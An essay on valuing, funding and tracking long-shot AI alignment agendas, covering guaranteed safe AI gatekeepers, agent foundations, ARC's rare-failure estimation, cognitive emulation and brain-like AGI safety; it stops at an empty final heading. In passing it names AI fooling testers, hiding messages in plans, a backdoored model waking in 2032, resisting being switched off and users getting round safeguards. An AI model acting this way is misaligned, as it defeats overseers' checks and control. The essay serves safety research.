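# Hits-based reasoning for long-shot AI alignment research: how to value, fund, track and stop it

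## What hits-based reasoning is and where alignment research uses it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Most of this work starts from existing models. Engineers at the large AI companies train a model, look at how it behaves, and train it further until it behaves better. This method has produced usable products and may keep working, but it may also fail once models can fool the people testing them. Some researchers have spent years on approaches that don't depend on this method.

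Such an approach is a research agenda, meaning a sustained programme of work with a stated problem, a method and an account of how success would reduce risk. In practice, the boundaries are loose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's yearly map of the field, says an agenda can be defined by shared methods, shared aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

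Hits-based reasoning judges a set of bets by its few large successes and accepts that most of the bets fail. In alignment research, it applies to moonshots, or long shots, which are agendas that will probably fail but would greatly reduce AI risk if they succeeded. One group wants mathematical guarantees that an AI's outputs stay within written safety rules. Another wants to find the brain circuits that make people care about one another and build something similar into machines. Ranking projects only by their chance of working would put nearly all of these below routine engineering.

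### Where the idea comes from

The term "hits-based" comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky argued for the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. He wrote that the organisation was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail", as long as the expected value was high enough.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky gives the example of two $1 million grants. The first would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

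That alone makes risk acceptable but doesn't make it attractive. Karnofsky expected the best giving to be risky partly because of historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm yields in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, and that is credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A donor with one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar. Karnofsky added that private donors are better placed than governments or companies to make such bets because they don't answer to voters or shareholders, and that venture capitalists already rely on a few big successes for their returns.

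Karnofsky also conceded that the examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the accompanying failures. He replied that each donor would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue, so the hits did not come from an enormous pool. This only partly answers the objection, because a short list of donors can still have paid for many failed projects, and Karnofsky picked the issues knowing that they had produced hits. Timing also matters more for alignment than it did for the pill, which would have been worth nearly as much five years later. An alignment method that comes after the first highly dangerous systems may be worth very little.

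Karnofsky then listed ordinarily sensible rules that a hits-based funder should drop. One is to demand strong evidence. Gathering good evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. Another is to defer to experts, although he would count it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with him. He also accepted some risk of being in an intellectual bubble, because the people best able to spot a neglected idea often know each other. His safeguards were to disclose the connections, look for the best counterarguments, and ask for views from staff with no personal ties to the grantee.

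What is left to separate a good long shot from a bad one? Karnofsky's working principles were to:

- judge how important, neglected and tractable the problem is;
- picture the best and the worst plausible outcome;
- know the field deeply, or trust someone who does;
- leave decisions to very few people, since committees tend to settle on what is easy to defend;
- find out why other funders passed.

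These are reasonable, but it is easy to read too much into them. Experts doubted many of the great hits early on, but they also doubted far more ideas that deserved it. Expert doubt therefore shouldn't rule out a grant or count in its favour.

Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving. Its current policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the two-grant example and most of the argument, but adds a caution. The funder now suspects that its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and counts this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. Optimism is a bigger problem for long shots. If the 10% chance of success in Karnofsky's example should have been 2%, the risky grant would prevent 100 deaths in expectation instead of 500, and many grants would have to fail before anyone noticed the error.

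The policy is also stricter about what a grantee must show. Staff still don't need conventional validation, but they want a clear strategy and goals, and outputs that an outsider can read. They only fund a project if they are sure what success would look like. Grant investigators forecast the odds of success and check the forecasts later. Having to describe success in advance could be difficult for a theory-heavy agenda, which mainly produces mathematics or concepts rather than experiments on current models, because its researchers may not know what a solution looks like until they are close to it.

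Coefficient Giving names some of its own hits and misses, but doesn't give a ratio between them. It began funding David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its grants for gene drives against malaria have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic-preparedness money its grantees lobbied for after COVID-19 was never authorised.

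### What an average hides

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million each, with the results below. The figures are invented.

| Grant | Deaths prevented | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 each | 0% |
| 6 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 30 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 50 | 1% |
| 9 | 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 4,800 | 96% |
| All ten | 5,000 | 100% |

The grants prevented an average of 500 deaths each, which matches Karnofsky's safe option, but no single grant prevented close to 500. The median is 10, and the average drops to about 22 without the tenth grant. If the funder had rejected that one application, the same staff using the same judgement would have had poor results for the decade.

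So a good average is weak support for any particular grant. Someone proposing an eleventh project can't claim a share of the 500. They have to show why this project has a real chance of being another grant 10. Most bets fail in both good and bad portfolios, so a high failure rate doesn't show which kind a funder has.

A track record also takes a long time to become informative. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of a hit, a funder who makes ten grants has a 35% chance of seeing no hits (0.9^10). To be 95% sure of at least one, the funder needs 29 grants. At a 1% chance each, the number is 299. Alignment has nowhere near 299 separate long-shot projects, and the ones it has are not independent, because most of them will be too late if dangerous systems come early.

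### A formula for one grant

Since the average won't settle it, each programme needs its own estimate. The following formula breaks the question into parts that people can argue about separately:

> value of funding = (added chance of technical success × chance it comes in time × chance it is adopted × value if all three hold) + partial payoffs − harms − cost

The first term is the *added* chance, meaning the difference this money or this researcher makes. If another funder would have stepped in, or someone else would have found the result anyway, the added chance is small however good the idea. (A grant can also buy speed and leave the chance of eventual success alone. The careful way to handle that is to work out the whole product with the grant and without it, and subtract.)

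The next two probabilities are conditional. The chance of arriving in time assumes that the work succeeds technically, and the chance that AI developers adopt the method assumes that it works and is ready. Otherwise it is easy to count the same problem twice, for example by lowering the chance of adoption because the result might be late.

The value if all three hold is the improvement over what would have happened otherwise, not the value of the whole future. Routine methods might have turned out to be good enough anyway. Partial payoffs are useful things left by a failed programme, such as software or trained people. Harms include making dangerous AI easier to build. Cost is what the money would have done elsewhere. For a researcher thinking of joining, the equivalent is their next-best job.

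In an invented example, ten researchers spend four years working on a system that checks an AI agent's actions against written safety rules. All the inputs are assumptions. At $250,000 per person per year, the programme costs $10 million. The grant adds 2 percentage points to the chance of technical success, a success has a 30% chance of coming in time, and developers then have a 25% chance of adopting it. The grant therefore adds 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670, to the chance of a success that comes in time and is adopted. If the funder would give up $20 billion of its ordinary grants to guarantee that outcome, the added chance is worth $30 million. After adding $3 million for partial payoffs and subtracting $5 million for harms and the $10 million cost, the programme has a net value of $18 million.

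That is a respectable return, but it depends heavily on the estimated probabilities. If the chance of coming in time is 15% instead of 30%, the surplus shrinks to $3 million. If the chance of adoption is also half as high, the programme loses $4.5 million. Nobody can confidently tell 15% from 30% here, so I would treat the result only as a reason to look more closely.

### The agendas and how many people work on them

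The table lists the main long-shot agendas, one per line. The last line, for comparison, is routine post-training, which Arb Research calls iterative alignment. The staffing figures are Arb Research's estimates of full-time staff for the year to November 2025. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people in every area.

| Agenda | What its researchers want to do | Full-time staff |
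|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Get AI to produce code or plans with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | Build an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals, and use it to check the actions of AI agents | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process would work if it had enough data, training and computing power | 5–10 |
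| Heuristic explanations | Explain a neural network formally enough to predict its rare, extreme behaviour | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Find a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AIs, and define alignment within it | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Make concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically exact | no estimate |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Work out how the brain produces social instincts and adapt some of them for AGI | 1–5 |
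| Cognitive emulation | Build AI that reasons in human-like steps that people can follow | no estimate |
| Whole brain emulation | Run a detailed copy of a human brain as software | no entry |
| Routine post-training | Adjust existing models until their outputs improve | over 500 |

The six long shots with an estimate total between 21 and 138 people, which may be too high because the review can count the same person under several agendas. The review lists Conjecture, the company behind cognitive emulation, among organisations with no public technical safety output that year. The numbers are all rough. Arb Research's team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and qualified the figure of 500 with "in some sense". No 2026 edition appears to be out yet, but the team put the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would not change these figures much.

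Long-shot agendas are attractive partly because few people work on them. One hire could double the staff of brain-like AGI safety but would add less than 0.2% to the staff of routine post-training. However, doubling the staff does not double the chance of success, and an agenda may be small because capable people considered it and chose to work on something else.

The estimate for Scientist AI is already out of date and may have been too low originally. LawZero, the non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with $30 million and more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). By February 2026 it was raising money to grow to over 200 staff, Hemmadi reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026). In September LawZero (2026) announced a commitment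 of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. An extra donor or researcher now makes a much smaller proportional difference there than in 2025.

With brain-like AGI safety, a different mistake would be to count its funder's spending on AGI as part of the agenda's budget. One to five people work on the agenda. The Astera Institute, which funds it, has also committed over $1 billion over the coming decade to its own AGI effort (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). That money is for building brain-inspired AGI, which McCaleb wants to be safe and aligned. The safety agenda is about what someone who builds such a system should put in its reward function, the part that determines what it finds good or bad, so that it cares whether people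 live or die. Steven Byrnes, the agenda's main researcher, calls this an open problem in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

The largest single bet in guaranteed safe AI has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million in funding according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a planned machine-learning team because the programme's leader now expected ordinary frontier models to supply many of the needed capabilities "by default". In terms of the formula, the added chance of technical success had fallen. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives a second reason, which concerns adoption. The original plan relied on a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's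 actions through only if they pass a safety check, and timely international agreement on using one had become less likely. Since May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has concentrated on mathematical tools for checking AI's work and on using them in cybersecurity.

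## Writing down what must be true: agendas built on proof and theory

The formula for valuing a grant includes the probability of technical success, which nobody can judge directly for something as broad as "provably safe AI". It's easier to ask what would have to be true for the agenda to work. Once someone lists these conditions separately, critics can challenge them one at a time, and a funder can see which one the money would help meet.

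The chance of success is then a product of conditional probabilities, as in the formula for a grant:

> P(success) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × …

Four conditions at 80% each leave a 41% chance. At 50% each, they leave 6%.

This method is easy to abuse, because anyone can push the product towards zero by splitting one condition into ten and giving each a probability slightly below one. People also forget that when one condition holds, the others are often more likely to hold too. A team that has modelled a power grid well has already learned much of what it needs to specify safe operation. And if either of two methods would be enough, the condition is only that at least one of them works. So the list should be short, and each condition should be one that a critic could show to be false.

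### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI suits this treatment because its proponents have published a list of its parts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that tests can find failures but can't show that none are left. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, and users still got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with a number for how safe they are, as bridges do. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

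Their design has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI's actions have effects. Engineers use it to work out what would happen if the AI did a given thing.
- The **safety specification** is an exact statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** is software that checks whether the AI's output meets the specification, assuming that the world behaves as modelled. In the strictest case it uses formal verification, which means proof by machine-checked mathematics.

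Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be an opaque simulator trained on data, a causal model that experts have fully audited, or a model proven faithful to the laws of physics. Specifications range from the gut feelings of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. A level 9 verifier gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure, relative to the world model.

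The AI can't act on the world directly. It must submit each proposed action to a gatekeeper, along with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. This could work even with an AI that nobody trusts or understands, because checking a proof takes little computation even if finding it takes an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines of code.

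A safe plan could still carry a hidden message to whoever reads it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct answer to the request. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

These guarantees are only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million, and about 37% if ε is one in 10,000.

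The agenda therefore needs four things to be true:

- The world model includes every effect that matters, and errs towards caution where it is unsure.
- The specification rules out the harms people care about and still permits useful actions.
- AI can find the proofs, and the verifier can check them, quickly enough to be of use.
- No action reaches the world without passing the gatekeeper.

### The claim that only proof will do

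Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to AGI guaranteed to be safe and under control. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. If no proof of a system's safety exists, they think a hostile AGI will very likely find the vulnerability and exploit it.

Their remedy covers hardware as well as software. Chips would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance, and a global industry standard would require all powerful hardware to work this way. They expect the programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would rewrite them as code with proofs attached.

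The point about falsehoods is correct, but it doesn't show that proof is the only path. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system can be safe without anyone having proved it, but reply that people couldn't then be highly confident of its safety. How much that matters depends on how good an attacker will be at finding holes, which is an empirical question.

The stronger claim also changes the valuation. Success is worth far more if every other route fails, but more conditions have to be met, because the standard has to cover every machine that could run a dangerous AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro and Tegmark, ask for less. They present guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio and expect partial successes to be useful.

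### Checking a DNA order

Suppose the ten researchers in the hypothetical programme from the last section start with DNA synthesis. An AI agent orders a sequence, and the machine must not make it unless the sequence is safe.

Both papers use DNA synthesis as an example. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that gets an AGI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make the DNA. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification is to refuse sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals and to accept beneficial ones. The verifier has to show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

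Taken literally, that requires a general theory of what molecules do to people. Ammann proposes a narrower approach that doesn't require simulating a whole body. A virus has to get into a cell to infect someone, so the researchers could model how each protein that the sequence codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone.

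Even this is demanding. If the sequence codes for 10 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds of surface protein, there are 50,000 possible pairs. If the specification allows a total risk of one in a million, the simplest way to guarantee that is to show that the risk from each pair is below one in 50 billion. A model of protein binding can be very accurate on average and still have no error limit anywhere near that small.

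The cell-entry specification also misses toxins, as well as harmless fragments that a customer could join together later. Ammann accepts that the check would block some helpful gene therapies, and proposes stockpiling antibodies against the proteins that fail the check and refusing synthesis only where no antibody is possible. Ammann says this is too hard for current technology.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could plausibly do this, but it is much less than the 2023 paper seemed to promise. The board would still have to answer the hard question of which sequences are harmful, and a laboratory that needs a new sequence would have to wait for approval. Dalrymple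 and colleagues also mention a version that blocks certain known pathogens. That would be more convenient for laboratories, but it wouldn't stop a newly designed virus.

### What critics doubt, and the replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that internal bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but no guarantee about the landing itself. A model of the physical world would also need detailed data about the starting state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises the same doubt about DNA in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a software-testing library with about a million users and likes formal methods, but he thinks proving that a sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

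Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. If all that matters is that a part stays below 50 degrees, the model only has to establish that it does. Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber hitting the ball, but a rough approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann says that nobody has certified how inaccurate that approximation can be, so the robot is evidence that crude models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee.

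Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI must predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI becomes that dangerous, good world models must be possible. But the gatekeeper's model has to be right about every action it lets through, while an attacker's predictions only have to be right for one plan. People also need to be able to audit the gatekeeper's model, and an AI's own predictions may come from a network that nobody can read.

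In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both cautious enough to be safe and precise enough to be useful, though he said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought the criticism was unfair so soon after the 2024 paper, when several funded projects were still under way.

The lack of specifications is a harder objection to answer. Nobody knows how to write "never give harmful advice" in a formal language, and an AI that optimises for a rough substitute may find the cases where the substitute fails. Ammann largely concedes this for chatbots, because natural language is too open. The proposal is instead to specify forbidden states in well-understood settings, such as power grids and supply chains. According to Hatfield-Dodds, advocates describe such settings when asked whether the method is feasible,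 but talk about the need for guarantees on powerful AI in general when asked why it matters. He has a point, and a funder who bases the chance of success on power grids can't then count the value of solving alignment as the payoff. Ammann's own list of benefits is more modest: more secure infrastructure, evidence that rivals can check without trusting each other, and a way to get useful work out of an AI that people don't trust.

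Critics also object that a proof covers only the model. Hatfield-Dodds says that this shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world, and he would rather have people study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others examine them. Dickson raises a more practical version of the objection, asking how a buyer can know that the physical machine is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. That is a good answer for chips and locks, but it doesn't help much with human bodies or societies, which nobody designed.

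Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro agree about today's large models, but reply that nobody has to verify the network itself because the gatekeeper checks its output.

The earlier estimate was that the invented programme would add 2 percentage points to the chance of technical success. Assume that without it the chances of meeting the conditions are 20% for an adequate world model, 50% for a usable specification given that model, 80% for proofs, and 50% for a gatekeeper that nothing can bypass, which multiply to 4%. To add 2 points, ten people would have to raise the chance of an adequate world model from 20% to 30% in four years. Perfecting proof software instead would add only 1 point. AI systems are also getting better at writing proofs without this programme, so the money would probably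 do more good on models and specifications.

### Agent foundations

Theory-heavy agendas are harder to break down because their researchers are still working out what the parts are. Agent foundations, for example, tries to make concepts such as agency exact. In Arb Research's summary of the plan, researchers first work out what it would mean for any optimising system to be aligned, whatever it is made of. That should lead to proofs that some things are impossible and to conditions that every aligned system must meet. Researchers would eventually use the theory to design AI that stays safe when it reflects on and changes itself.

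This might matter to a company that relies on a theoretical argument about how an AI will behave. For example, an influential argument holds that an AI which is unsure what people want will let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of their wishes. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed*, one of the 2025 papers on Arb Research's list, disputes this on the grounds that the AI may not value learning, or may not expect to learn what people really want.

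Other work from that year is further from practice. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter formalised how a standard mathematical ideal of intelligence fails when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. A related group studies "tiling", the question of whether an AI that modifies itself or builds a successor can keep its goals intact. Arb Research estimates that this group has between one and ten people.

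These results mostly find faults in existing ideas. That is consistent with an early stage of the plan, but also with an agenda that never produces a design. For the agenda to succeed, a theory general enough to cover the AI systems that companies build has to exist, and researchers have to find it and turn it into a design or a test. Engineers also need to be able to tell whether a particular system meets the theory's assumptions. A theorem about agents that maximise a utility function doesn't help with a language model unless someone can show that the model behaves like such an agent.

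### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants an alternative to proof that is weaker but might work directly on neural networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, whereas a heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that the parts are unrelated, and researchers revise it when they find a connection. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the digits of π as an example. Someone who treats the digits as random would make a best guess that one in ten is a zero, and anyone who finds a pattern can correct that guess.

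ARC wants such explanations mainly because of rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would miss the failure 99.9% of the time, but a product with a billion uses a day would hit it about once a day. Rare failures can also become common when the inputs change. Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

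The alternative is to estimate the risk from the network's internal structure. Suppose a disaster requires two internal signals at once, and each is on for one input in 100,000. If the signals are unrelated, researchers can calculate the risk as one in 10 billion without running a test. But if the same thing triggers both, the risk is one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times higher, so the method's accuracy depends on how well researchers search for such connections.

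ARC's earlier, broader goal was to get an AI to report what it knows. Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera will show, and a burglar tampers with the camera. The AI might predict normal footage while in some sense knowing about the burglar. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports difficulty thinking of experiments on current models that would test this. In 2025 ARC settled on the more concrete target of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Eric Neyman wrote in *ARC progress update* (2025) that progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first worked there in 2022. That is an insider's impression, but outsiders can at least check results against a target like this.

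The first clear result came in 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, in which ARC's researchers studied multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network) with random weights. For wide networks, their method estimated the average output more efficiently than sampling, both in theory and in experiments, without running the network. ARC then opened a contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. It has also found fairly general methods for a family of related problems involving random products.

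ARC wants to do this for any trained network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the result, compares the task to a proof by induction in which random networks are part of the base case. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. The gap is large because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no hidden triggers to find. The result makes it more plausible that this kind of estimation can work at all, but it is weak evidence that anyone could use it to catch a model that is waiting for 2032.

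The agenda also assumes that there is always an explanation. ARC has turned part of this assumption into a "no-coincidence" conjecture. Roughly, if a network has a property that would be wildly unlikely by chance, there should be an explanation that a computer can check efficiently. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, 2025) proposes a class of random networks as a test case, because their outputs are nearly independent. If the conjecture is false, some dangerous behaviour might have no usable explanation.

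Even if explanations exist, researchers have to find them with reasonable resources, including for behaviour that makes no difference in ordinary tests. They must also define a catastrophe clearly enough to estimate its probability, and know roughly what inputs the AI will receive. David Matolcsi's critique, which Arb Research lists, came out before most of the recent progress, so it leaves out much of what ARC now considers central, according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director who rejoined ARC in 2026 still calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

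### The weakest conditions

In the table, the entries for agent foundations are inferences from the agenda's stated plan, since Arb Research lists no critics of it.

| Agenda | What must be true | Weakest to critics | Weakest to proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Cautious and complete world model; usable specification; fast proofs; no way round the gatekeeper | The world model, then the specification | Producing models and specifications quickly enough, even with AI's help |
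| Provably safe systems (Tegmark and Omohundro) | All of the above; powerful chips that run only code with proofs; a worldwide standard | Proofs about biology and other physical systems | In 2023, writing verified code and its proofs at scale |
| Agent foundations | A theory that covers real AI systems; a design or test that follows from it; a way to check its assumptions | Whether the theory applies to trained neural networks | Getting the basic definitions right |
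| Heuristic explanations | Dangerous behaviour has an explanation; researchers can find it affordably; a clear definition of catastrophe; realistic inputs | Finding explanations in trained networks | The step from random networks to trained ones |

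## Writing down what must be true: agendas built on human-like minds

Guaranteed safe AI needs someone to write down what counts as safe, and its critics doubt that anyone can. Cognitive emulation, brain-like AGI safety and whole brain emulation try to avoid this problem by starting from the human mind, since most people behave decently most of the time without a written specification.

Cognitive emulation would copy people's reasoning, brain-like AGI safety would copy their social drives, and whole brain emulation would copy the brain itself. Each has its own conditions for success, but all three can succeed only if a human-like mind is safe enough for the work people would give it.

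### Cognitive emulation

The AI company Conjecture announced this agenda in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. The company wanted to build AI whose abilities engineers can predict and limit. In its example, a chess program should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

Conjecture wants each step of reasoning to do what a person's thinking would do at that point, with no unexplained computation underneath. The step can run on a neural network or on ordinary code. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and says engineers should use as little of it as they can and keep track of where it is. It compares this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label any code that might break the usual memory rules.

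The finished system should have five properties:

- Its parts are ones that people can understand and build.
- It contains little enough Magic that engineers can put limits on what it could do.
- Its behaviour and abilities don't change suddenly.
- It stays roughly within the human range of ability, and fails in the ways people fail.
- A careful user can point it at many different tasks without it becoming dangerous.

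Conjecture also proposed a test. A plan that relies on people should still work in much the same way if these systems replace them.

All this describes the result but says little about how to achieve it. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI possible. At the start of 2024 the company was "all in" on the agenda, and described a method that breaks cognitive tasks into basic building blocks and uses new fine-tuning techniques and synthetic data. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* is closer to a product pitch. It offers language models trained for specific, predictable tasks, which customers link into workflows with "AI macros". Given the lack of public output that Arb Research noted, outsiders can't tell how close Conjecture has come to the five properties.

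For the agenda to succeed, these things have to be true:

- People can break expert thinking into steps that they understand.
- The steps add up to a system that is capable enough to matter, without an opaque model doing the real work.
- Engineers can tell in advance what the whole system can't do.
- Developers and users leave the limits in place.

In the workflow version, an auditor can read what passes from one step to the next, but if each step is a language model, the step itself is opaque and still contains Magic. Larger steps would make the system more capable but harder to understand.

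Chess is also an awkward example for Conjecture. The company concedes that its route to AGI is slower, and compares it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a lot of bespoke human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a simpler system that taught itself. Conjecture hopes to use its systems to speed up research on aligning more powerful AI. But people find it very hard to write down expert work like research as steps, so the agenda would have to succeed at the kind of work where the Deep Blue comparison suggests it is weakest.

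In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation* at the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the agenda was disconnected from everyone else's work and would matter only if Conjecture was "extraordinarily successful". Another thought it was good for a proposal to be so different. Hits-based reasoning supports the second view, but a funder who accepts it should expect little of value if the agenda fails. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* warns that if the design worked, rivals would copy it, perhaps without its safety properties. If Conjecture kept the system to itself, everyone else would have to take its safety on trust.

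### Brain-like AGI safety

In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem centres on the cortex and runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. The steering subsystem centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired, and supplies the rewards, for example by making pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards.

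This resembles actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The system uses its model of the world to predict what a plan would lead to. An "actor" chooses among plans, a "critic" predicts how rewarding each will be, and the rewards that follow correct the critic's predictions. Suppose someone hears that a friend is ill. If the steering subsystem makes the thought of the friend's distress unpleasant, the learning subsystem will come to favour plans that relieve it, such as a visit, even though the idea of visiting is not hardwired.

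Byrnes hopes to find out how the steering subsystem does this and write something similar for an AGI. In late 2024 he published a sketch of how compassion and norm-following might work in the brain, and he spent 2025 trying to turn it into an alignment method. *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of that year, compares the work to wading through waist-deep mud. He had found neuroscience much easier, because a question about the brain certainly has an answer and there is usually plenty of experimental evidence. Brain-like AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can experiment on it, and there may be no way to align it.

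Byrnes has two rough plans. One is to give the AGI particular desires directly, such as wanting to follow the law. He worries that these desires would not last as the AGI kept learning, met new situations and revised its concepts. The AGI's motivation would also be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

The other plan is to copy human social instincts into the reward function. Its main attraction is that some people turn out wise and kind. But Byrnes suspects that these instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has too much power. Those conditions might have to last for as long as the AGI runs, and he doubts developers could arrange that. He thinks both plans have "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all".

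Byrnes's own forecast makes this worse, because he expects AGI to improve very quickly and end as a single superintelligence with no equals to keep it in check. If he is right about both the forecast and the instincts, copying the instincts won't be enough.

The agenda's conditions are roughly these:

- The first highly dangerous AI learns in a brain-like way, or at least enough like it for the results to carry over.
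- Researchers can find out which parts of the steering subsystem produce kindness.
- Those parts have the same effect in a machine that has no human body, childhood or peers.

Byrnes guesses that language models will level off before they reach AGI. He admitted at the end of 2025 that they hadn't yet, and they kept improving through 2026. He also argues, without relying on that guess, that nobody knows which kind of algorithm will lead to AGI, and that far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AGI than for AGI from language models. That is a fair reason to fund the agenda as a hedge, but it doesn't make the agenda more likely to succeed. If a funder gives brain-like AGI a 20% chance of coming first and expects the work to be no help with other kinds of AGI, the agenda's chance of success can't be above 20%.

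Finding the right parts may be easier than it sounds. In *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* (2022), Byrnes argues that building brain-like AGI takes far less knowledge than fully understanding the brain. He compares it to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Unfortunately, needing less knowledge also makes it easier for someone to build the AGI before anyone knows what to put in its reward function.

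The condition about machines without human lives looks weakest. Byrnes said he didn't yet know what would happen if someone built an AGI with human-like social instincts, and he made this question a priority for 2026. He aimed to make progress towards a solution, including draft code for reward functions and training environments, or towards a proof that there isn't one, and a funder would benefit from either.

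### Whole brain emulation

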